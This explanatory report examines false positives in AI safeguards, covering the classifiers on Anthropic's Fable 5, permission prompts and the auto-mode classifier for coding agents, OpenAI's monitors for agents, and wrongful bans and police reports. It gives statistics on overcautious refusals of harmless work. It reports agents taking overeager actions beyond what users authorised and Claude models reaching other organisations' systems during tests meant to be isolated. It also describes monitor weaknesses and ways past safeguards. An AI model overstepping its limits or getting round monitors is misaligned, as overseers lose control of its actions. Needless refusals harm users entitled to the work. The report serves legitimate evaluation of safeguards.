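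Although the broad filter blocked many harmless requests, it apparently could still miss harmful ones. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test before the launch. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic suspended access to the model for all customers on June 12 after the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals. The government reportedly gave the order because Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic later restored access.

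### What users ran into

If people working in biology account for 3% of sessions, all of their sessions could fall back to the weaker model and the average could still be below 5%.

A small outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows roughly how uneven the blocks were. It tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic exam set, 15 from each of eight subjects.

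| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Claude Opus 4.8, the fallback model at launch, answered all 120 questions. The overall block rate of 36% means little because it depends on which subjects the tester picked. With only 15 questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance. The test is also undated and describes the classifier at one moment. But the classifier blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, so it was plainly blocking the subject, as Anthropic said it intended.

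Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 was silently switching to another model in Claude Code, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. The article says this could happen on a user's first message. The classifiers also read files and saved memory, which may explain the early switches, since an epidemiologist's project folder is full of words about disease.

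Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that other users said harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task. Stopping an agent can do more damage than refusing a chat message. In the exam test, Claude Code returned an error instead of a weaker model's answer, and the tester warned that one such error could halt a larger job involving several agents.

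The classifiers also hampered security work. On its help page for Fable 5, Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates for this work, even though the model can help with routine tasks. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a product they were responsible for. Claude Code found one that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer had also wanted to check whether published attack code would work against the product, a typical dual-use request.

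### What an 85% fall in fallbacks means

On August 7, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now explain lab results and symptoms, help students and support clinicians. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

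The 85% is the drop in fallbacks, and the share of the original fallbacks that were mistakes could be higher or lower. Suppose the same requests produced 1,000 fallbacks before the change and 150 after it. If the 850 requests that now get through are all harmless and the remaining 150 are all harmful, 85% of the original fallbacks were mistakes. If 100 of the 150 are harmless too, 95% were mistakes. If instead the 150 are all harmful and so are 200 of the 850, only 65% were mistakes, and the new classifier misses 200 harmful requests that the old one caught.

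Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement gives no detection rate for either version. Anthropic attributes the change both to the classifier getting better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones and to moving the boundary to allow more. Without detection rates, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

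The scope of the 85% figure has also changed. The August announcement applies it to all biology-related fallbacks, while Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version of the model, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions would be equivalent only if nearly all the fallbacks had come from such requests. Under the narrower description, a virologist might have seen no improvement.

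The cybersecurity figures in the Fable 5.1 announcement have a similar problem. The announcement says that the new safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives and that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. But Anthropic had also decided to let Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them, so some of the drop must come from allowing requests the company had previously meant to block. Users benefit either way, but the part of the drop that comes from the policy change isn't evidence of a more accurate classifier.

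### Downgrades that users could not see

At first, if Anthropic's Fable 5 detected that a user was developing frontier language models, it would make its help less effective without telling them. Anthropic described this policy in the system card, the long technical document that accompanied the launch, and many developers were angry when they found it.

Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did in biology and cybersecurity, and API users would get a reason for each refusal. Its spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined these classifiers. Simon Willison, who writes about AI tools, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

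A hidden downgrade helps the company because an attacker can't easily tell when a new wording has worked. But the secrecy also makes false alarms much harder to find. A user who gets a poor answer will probably blame the model or the prompt, and may act on the answer. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and says these reports help it narrow its safeguards, but users can't report a block they don't know about.

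### Fallbacks, safe completions and verified access

A visible fallback is much milder than a refusal, but it still has drawbacks. The message that triggered the switch stays in the conversation, so a user who returns to Fable 5 may set off the classifier again. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged message pauses the conversation instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that flagged API requests fail unless the developer has set up a fallback in advance.

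A fallback to an older model is also least useful to the people who most need the stronger one. A student who asks about giraffes loses almost nothing, but a chemist designing a new drug may have chosen Fable 5 because the older model couldn't do the work.

In 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", so it judges whether the answer would be dangerous instead of whether the request sounds dangerous. A server administrator who asks about a published attack might get instructions for updating the software but no attack code. Those instructions alone aren't enough to prove that the update worked, and a user may not realise that something is missing.

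The third option is to verify users. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program for research organisations, and both give approved users looser safeguards. Verification lowers the base rate of harmful sessions, so the service can require stronger evidence before it blocks. In the worked example, where a miss was 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, evidence 10 times as common in harmful sessions as in harmless ones was enough. If only 1 in 1,000,000 sessions by verified users is harmful, the service should require evidence 1,000 times as common, and most of the false alarms should disappear.

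./techtipsy complained, though, that applying to the cyber programme required a government identity document and a wait of several business days, that applicants had to give up exemptions from data retention, and that Anthropic might still reject them. A company planning next year's research can tolerate a wait of a few days, but an attack on an open security hole could be over before the application is decided.

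The programmes also leave people out. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. The company said it was working with the US government to expand access to others. The life sciences programme accepts organisations, which is little help to an independent researcher. Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that it is also considering "account trust signals" as it refines the safeguards for its Opus models. That could spare people the paperwork, but it could also count against anyone with a new account and give people a reason to steal trusted ones.

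### What fallbacks did to benchmark scores

Fable 5's safeguards also interfered with independent tests of its abilities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, says evaluators had to choose between scoring the combined service that customers get, by including the fallback model's answers, and scoring Fable 5 alone, by counting each refusal as a failure.

Counting fallback answers made little difference on most tests. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, gave Fable 5 an overall score of 75.14% with fallbacks and 74.92% without them. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallbacks, ranking second, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, ranking 94th. The gap of nearly 38 points consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so neither score measures how much science Fable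 5 knows.

Artificial Analysis, which had access before the launch, found that Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 still ranked first with the fallback answers included. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, while the pass rate on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 was 17.6%. The diverted tasks may have been harder, which could explain some of the difference.

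In Claude Code, the answer didn't show which model had written it. The switch appeared in a separate log, which evaluators had to search to separate the two models' work. A careless evaluator could easily have published Opus 4.8's results under Fable 5's name.

Anthropic's own tests give a cleaner measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. They are the same model with different safeguards, so the safeguards probably account for most of the five-point difference, though some of it could be chance. A customer who uses Fable 5.1 for similar work gets the lower performance even if none of their requests are dangerous.

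Anthropic requires most customers to let it keep Fable 5's prompts and answers for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and partly to find false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluations because it would have had to hand over its secret questions. Collecting data that could help reduce false alarms can therefore also discourage use, especially by anyone with confidential material.

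### Gemini's stricter filters

Google's Gemini app seems to have become much stricter in late August 2026, but the evidence comes mostly from complaints. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) reports that an app update arrived around August 26, and its release notes didn't mention filters. Users then said Gemini was refusing fiction involving blood or injury, sometimes with a suggestion to call a crisis helpline. One user said it treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. Others reported that a single flagged message could delete a whole conversation.

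The app's rating on Google's Play Store reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars after the update. A drop that large suggests that many people disliked something about the new version. It doesn't measure how many requests the filters blocked, because angry users are more likely to leave reviews and the update may have changed other things.

One user ran 26 tests and concluded that Google's filters blocked harmless creative writing while letting explicit images through. The user was a critic who chose the cases, so they are weak evidence about an app with so many users. If they are typical, Google needs a better detector, not just a different threshold.

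### Do blocked users go elsewhere?

After the safeguard stopped the repair, the engineer at ./techtipsy turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including GLM 5.3 on servers in the European Union. With their help, the engineer proved that the security problem was real, fixed it and confirmed that the fix worked. The engineer also pointed out that criminals can use the same models with the safeguards removed, and don't have to apply to anyone.

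This is one person's account, but it shows how a false alarm can waste effort without reducing risk. If an open-weight model can do the task, blocking it on a stronger model protects nobody and wastes an honest user's afternoon. The argument against blocking is much weaker where the stronger model can do something the open-weight ones can't, which is Anthropic's reason for caution in biology. It gets stronger as open-weight models improve, so a block that was justified at launch may not be justified a year later.

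There is little evidence on how many users have switched. Scientific American quotes an expert, Woodward, who feared that the US government's order against Fable 5 would put people off American companies and let Chinese developers take the market. That was a prediction about losing a whole model, which disrupts users much more than an occasional refusal. Companies also choose open-weight models to save money or to keep their data on their own computers, so growth in the use of these models wouldn't prove that refusals were the cause.

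A company could learn more from its own records by comparing users who had a false alarm with similar users who narrowly avoided one. If those who had a false alarm were noticeably less active a month later, the false alarms probably drove some of them away. The comparison is fairest for requests that scored just above or just below the classifier's threshold, because they are nearly alike and which ones get flagged is close to chance.

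## Monitors and permission prompts for AI agents

A safeguard often interrupts an AI agent partway through a job, when the agent may already have changed files or sent data. Companies that sell coding agents have two main ways to check actions that might do damage, such as running a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). The software can ask the user to approve each action, or it can have an AI model judge it.

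A permission prompt is an alarm with the lowest possible threshold. It appears for every action of a certain type, so it misses almost no dangerous actions of that type, but nearly all of its alarms are false. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. If users had caught every dangerous action, at most 3% of the prompts would have been true alarms. The real share is probably much lower, since people also reject commands when they think of a better way to do the task.

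A 97% approval rate could mean that the agent nearly always proposes sensible commands, rather than that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything automatically. Finding out how carefully people read the prompts required planting commands that they should reject.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the prompt's text had changed. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, its automated alternative to prompts.

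| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. Using both would have raised the total only to 89.6%, because the testers stopped just 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. However, these testers had been approving prompts all session, and someone who saw only a few prompts a day might read them more carefully.

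Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like the cry-wolf effect, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If testers worked at their own pace, the ones who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue also can't be the main problem, since testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session.

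The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they weren't working on their own code and would lose nothing if it was deleted. But each of them saw a dangerous command in a single session, which is probably far more often than a normal user does, and the danger was obvious. These differences bias the result in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either effect.

Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the study, and it didn't report in its announcement how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier rejected. Still, even if people caught four times as many dangerous commands in their own projects as the testers did, they would catch 54%, well below the classifier's 89%.

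Data from real use supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also count only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if it did as much damage.

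### How users avoid the prompts

Many users have reduced the number of permission prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command. Another 43% have rules for programs such as Python, which also allow almost anything because these programs can run any code the agent writes. If both figures are shares of all active users, nearly all users with a rule have a very broad one.

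62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. If dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions and people catch 13.6% of the ones they see, the prompts would stop about 10 of every 100 dangerous commands. Broad "don't ask again" rules would lower that number further.

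A rule that stops permission prompts for harmless actions also stops them for any dangerous actions it covers. Auto mode therefore ignores the broadest rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says interactive sessions now start in it on every plan.

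Some users go back to manual approval when a mistake would be serious. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at Gusto who checks each action by hand when a session can change the company's live systems. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes to such systems. This makes sense if people pay more attention when they have chosen to review something and know what could go wrong. The study of testers didn't cover reviews of this kind, so it doesn't show how much more people would catch in them.

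### The classifier behind auto mode

Auto mode doesn't send every action to its classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the software decides:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user's remaining rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead too, because the user can review them later.
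3. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to a fast filter that answers only yes or no. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the filter flags an action, the classifier looks at it again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

Anthropic tested the system on its own employees' actions and on data-leak attempts it had generated for the test. The "overeager" actions in the table are those where the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

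| | Fast filter alone | With the slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (of 52 real ones) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (of 1,000 synthetic ones) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Whether it is better overall depends on how common dangerous actions are. If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, the slower check prevents about 7,800 false alarms for each additional miss, so it is worse only if a miss is more than about 7,800 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, that threshold falls to about 780.

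The 17% comes from about nine misses, so the true rate could easily be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected that the action was dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix outweighed the benefits.

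The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. Anthropic also tried a version that received only the actions. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

A false alarm does little damage here because the agent gets a message explaining the block and usually finds another way to do the task. Anthropic says the result is a single retry. But when a job runs with no user present, the software ends the process after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. An agent that tries three ways of doing the same harmless thing may well hit the same mistake each time, so three false alarms in a row may be more common than the 0.4% rate would imply if errors were independent, which is almost never.

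Anthropic has since updated the classifier using attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared with Anthropic the ones that succeeded. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Most of the change came from giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public, which suggests a better detector. But the announcement doesn't include a new false positive rate, so a lower threshold could explain part of the gain.

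A monitor also adds less when the agent it watches already resists attacks. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, hid malicious instructions in material that agents read. None of its 720 attempts worked on the newest Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% worked with permission checks off, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. OpenAI's automated reviewer made a larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which followed 19.03% of the instructions with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer.

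### AmPermBench

An independent test of auto mode found far higher error rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the instructions left out something important, such as which files or servers the agent could touch. Anthropic's example of a vague request is "clean up old branches", which doesn't say whether the user means only the copies on their own computer. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something during the benchmark, AmPermBench, and the researchers checked each against a record of what the user had authorised.

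| | Anthropic's test | AmPermBench, all actions | AmPermBench, actions the classifier saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions missed | 17% | 81.0% | 70.3% |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% | – | 31.9% |

Part of the difference comes from actions the classifier never saw. Auto mode lets agents edit files inside the project without a check, and 36.8% of the actions in AmPermBench were such edits. When the usual command for a task wasn't available, the agents often got the same result by editing a file. The two miss rates imply that about 36% of the dangerous actions were edits of this kind, which even a perfect classifier would have missed.

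The rest of the difference comes from the tasks. The classifier blocked 29.7% of the dangerous actions it saw and 31.9% of the harmless ones. Youden's J was about zero, meaning the classifier did not separate dangerous actions from harmless ones, and changing the threshold can't fix that. When the user hasn't said what the agent may touch, the messages and commands often don't show whether an action is allowed, so it would be better for the agent to ask.

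Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the two tests cover very different work. Arithmetic supports this. If the classifier blocked 31.9% of harmless actions in ambiguous tasks and none elsewhere, ambiguous tasks would need to supply only about 1.3% of harmless actions to produce an overall rate of 0.4%. Engineers who give vague instructions might therefore see false blocks often, even if those who write precise ones almost never do. Their test dates from April 2026, before the changes Anthropic made with Apollo, so the current classifier may do better.

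### Judging a command by what it does

Classifiers also make mistakes because the text of a command doesn't always reveal its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old build files and recompiles a program. It deletes only temporary files in one project, but deletes the source code in another whose build instructions are written differently.

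Their system, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to allow it. It first saves a copy of the agent's workspace, which is sealed off from the internet. It then runs the command, records which files changed and which connections the program attempted, and gives a language model a short report. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent sees the output. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

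Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Caper let harm through in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked one of the harmless twins (1.0%). Six existing systems let harm through in 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks. Systems that judged only text tended to block both a dangerous command and its twin, because they could see no difference between them. Observing a command's effects reduced both harm and false blocks, whereas asking a model to predict the effects reduced only harm.

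The six systems included auto mode, but the researchers ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its result is weak evidence of how the version that Anthropic's customers use performs. Caper also can't undo actions outside the workspace, such as sending an email, so it cuts off internet access, which many agents need to do their jobs.

*Parallax* (2026) describes another agent safeguard, whose false alarm rate depended heavily on its setting. It blocked none of 50 ordinary development actions at its default setting and 18 of them (36%) at its strictest. Because the test covered only 50 actions, the default setting could still block around 6% of ordinary actions in general.

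A company can also decide before the task begins which permissions the agent will need. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), one classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so in 11%. The paper argues for strictness with high-risk permissions, because an attacker can't exploit permissions the agent doesn't have. This makes sense for access to a payroll database, but if a fifth of tasks fail or need a person to step in, employees have a strong reason to ask for blanket permissions, just as Claude Code users wrote blanket rules.

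### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI monitors its own employees' coding agents by reviewing their sessions after they end. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that a model, GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time, read each session's actions and reasoning within 30 minutes and passed suspicious cases to people. Over five months, it covered tens of millions of sessions. No real session reached the highest severity level, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts.

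If there were 20 million sessions, one in 20,000 produced a moderate alert, or about seven alerts a day. A small team can investigate that many properly. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system, so reviewers also had regular practice with true alarms.

The low number of alerts doesn't show that the monitor is accurate, because a monitor that missed nearly everything would also raise few. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, and others that they hadn't. This is some evidence of a high detection rate, but employees tend to report incidents that are easy to notice. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (October 2026) reported that METR, a nonprofit that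 evaluates AI systems, had found several new vulnerabilities in a pilot test of OpenAI's monitoring.

OpenAI also monitors agents that other companies build on its models. *Misalignment monitoring*, its guide for developers, says the system looks for agents that may be misreading their instructions when they handle sensitive data or make destructive changes. If it finds a possible problem, it can stop the conversation without human involvement. OpenAI tells developers not to retry the work automatically and to have a person compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. There is no general way to resume a stopped conversation.

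According to the guide, the monitor can flag legitimate activity, and a flag doesn't prove that anyone did anything wrong. An alert's explanation gives at most the name of a category, and for some customers it is blank, so a developer may have to search the agent's records without knowing what to look for. The monitor also runs in the background while the agent keeps working, so a harmful action may be over before the agent is stopped, and stopping the agent doesn't reverse the action.

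Some ways of connecting a developer's software to OpenAI allow automatic stops, others produce only alerts, and an older type isn't covered at all. A developer who has lost a day's work to a false stop could avoid another by changing the connection, but would also lose the protection.

### What a false stop costs on a long task

An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck about an agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and finished three pieces of work. With permission prompts, it would probably have stopped at the first one and waited until morning. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default.

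Suppose a seven-hour run like this makes 60 checked actions an hour, 420 in all, and the monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of them. The run would have one or two false blocks on average. The engineer would never notice if each block led to just one retry, but about four runs in five would fail if any false block ended the run.

If a stopped run has to start again from the beginning, the expected number of actions needed to finish is

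$$\frac{(1-q)^{-n} - 1}{q}$$

where $n$ is the number of actions in the task and $q$ is the chance that the monitor wrongly stops the agent at any one of them.

| False stops per action | Chance that a seven-hour run is stopped | Average working time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 81% | 18.3 hours |
| 0.1% | 34% | 8.7 hours |
| 0.01% | 4% | 7.1 hours |

The time lost to false stops rises much faster than the length of the task. With a false stop rate of 0.1%, a 28-hour task would take 73 hours on average. A monitor that is good enough for twenty-minute jobs may therefore be useless for jobs that last days, and companies that want agents to work longer will need lower false positive rates just to keep delays from getting worse.

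These averages assume that errors are independent and that nothing survives a stop. In practice, files usually survive, so an agent that saves its progress every hour would lose at most an hour of work, plus anything it had learned but not written down. But the averages also leave out the time a stopped agent waits for someone to restart it. If a monitor wrongly stops the Nuro run at midnight and the engineer sees it at 9 a.m., a fresh start finishes at 4 p.m. instead of 5 a.m. OpenAI's guide doesn't give a false stop rate, so developers can't work out in advance which row of the table applies to them.

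Blocking one action and stopping the whole run therefore need separate thresholds. If a false block wastes one minute and the harm would take 1,000 minutes to repair, the monitor should block an action when the chance of harm is above about 0.1%. If a false stop wastes seven hours, the monitor should stop the run only when the chance of the same harm is above about 30%. That threshold should be higher still if the stop often comes too late to prevent the harm.

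Interruptions may also reduce how much people get done, but that is harder to measure. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. The engineers who adopted it may already have been the heaviest users, so prompts probably don't explain all of that difference.

### How many alerts turn out to be true

None of the figures for these monitors include the share of alerts that proved true. IT Brief UK's account of OpenAI's system gives the number of moderate alerts but not how many were real problems. Anthropic's articles on auto mode give false positive and miss rates, but calculating that share also requires the base rate of dangerous actions. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, about 17% of blocks would be correct for a classifier with a 0.4% false positive rate and a 17% miss rate. If 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, about 2% would be correct.

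Anthropic has published figures that show roughly how many of the flags in one large search led to serious incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. To look for more, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude then read. Claude identified the same four incidents as serious and found no others.

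That is one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. At five minutes per transcript, one person would have needed about 380 years of full-time work to read everything that was flagged. A very low threshold was reasonable because a model read the transcripts, nobody was waiting for the result, and false alarms interrupted no one. However, the flags marked signs of internet access rather than misconduct, so the ratio of incidents to flags can't be used to judge the accuracy of Anthropic's everyday monitoring.

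Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers that monitoring in an appendix. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough rather than because of the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

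## False flags that lead to bans, police reports or school discipline

People can lose an email account or face armed police when a safeguard wrongly flags them and passes the flag on. These harms are more serious than the work a user loses when a monitor wrongly stops an AI agent.

### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a ChatGPT conversation can reach the police. Classifiers and other automated tools scan for signs of planned violence. Trained reviewers read the flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on. A small share of cases get a deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may message the parent when it detects signs of acute distress, but it does not share the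 conversation. In April 2026 OpenAI said adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact too.

| Step | What a false alarm does | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Uses a few minutes of a reviewer's time | The reviewer dismisses it |
| Ban | Cuts the user off from the service and any files in it | A successful appeal |
| Message to a parent or school | Reveals something private | Nobody can take it back |
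| Police report | Can lead to questioning, a search or an arrest | An investigation, and the experience remains |

At each step, the case goes to someone with more power, who often knows less about how it began and may assume that the people before them checked carefully.

### A father's medical photographs

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom the New York Times called Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen groin. A nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment, Gizmodo reported, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. Google's software flagged the photographs as child sexual abuse material, and Google disabled his account two days after he took them.

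Mark lost his email, phone number and files, and could no longer log in to some other services, according to Information Age. Tsai's *Google Account Deleted Due to CSAM False Positive* quotes the Times report that Google rejected Mark's appeal without further explanation. Google had also reported him to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports, which led to a police investigation. PhoneArena's *Man cleared by cops after taking medical photo of his kid* reports that the police cleared him but Google kept the ban.

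The photographs were innocent because the nurse had asked for them, so a human reviewer who saw only the images could easily have made the same mistake as the software. The police were able to look into the circumstances, but they reached their conclusion at the end of the process, and it didn't change the original decision.

Google now reviews appeals in these cases up to twice, and users can add information the second time. It restores the account if an appeal succeeds and closes the case after a second refusal. Even rare mistakes could affect many people. In 2021 Google filed more than 600,000 reports of child abuse material and disabled more than 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). If one ban in 1,000 was a mistake, about 270 people were in Mark's position that year.

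### Why "not criminal" doesn't mean "false"

Police in other countries receive many of these reports through NCMEC. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,000 in 2024 and found that a little under half were not relevant under German criminal law. A company can correctly report an image that is legal in Germany but breaks American law or the company's own rules, or an image of a person whose age nobody can establish. The German share is therefore not an error rate, although critics of automated scanning sometimes treat it as one.

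In 2020 the Irish police received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC. They confirmed 852 (20%) as abuse material and classed 471 (11%) as false positives. The other 68% were in neither group. The error rate is therefore 11% if only the false positives count as errors, or 80% if every unconfirmed report does. The share of reported people who had done nothing wrong probably lies in between, since a report can concern an innocent person without strictly being a false positive.

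These reports also have a far better record than most alarms about rare harms. In a single year, over 100,000 of the German reports were criminally relevant, and some involved children who were being abused. The record is better partly because companies compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which rarely match anything else. Mark's photographs were new, so no fingerprint could have matched them and the software had to classify their content.

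AI companies now send such reports too. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC from January to June 2026. Even if half of such reports led to no charge, cutting their number for that reason would be a mistake. It would be better for police to check each report quietly before they search anyone's home, and for the company to review the ban when police clear someone.

### Alerts about students

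Some American schools use software that scans what students write and upload on school accounts. Gaggle, one of these products, sent more than 1,200 alerts to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. Officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including more than 200 set off by homework, according to an Associated Press analysis published by Fortune (2025). Being right about a third of the time is good for a system that looks for rare harms, though some of the correct alerts may have involved things much milder than a threat to someone's life.

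Students in a photography class had to go to the principal's office because Gaggle had flagged their work for nudity. The software had automatically deleted the pictures, so only students with copies elsewhere could prove they were innocent (WUSF, 2025). The district later changed the settings. An account ban can cause the same problem if the evidence for an appeal is in the account.

A 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke in an online chat with classmates, and police arrested her after the school's software flagged it, according to The Morning Sun's *Schools are using AI surveillance to protect students*. Her mother agreed that the joke was wrong but had never expected an arrest. The software flagged the kind of language it was built to detect, so a more accurate detector might have flagged the joke too. The adults who received the alert should have responded more mildly, for example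 by calling her mother.

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. Educators say the software has saved lives, but the total doesn't show how many of those children may be alive because of an alert and how many may have spent time in a psychiatric ward over words they didn't mean. The Knight Institute, which has sued over school surveillance, cites the Associated Press' finding that no independent research has confirmed that these products work. It also describes cases in which monitoring revealed details of students' sexuality against their wishes, which can't be undone by a later correction.

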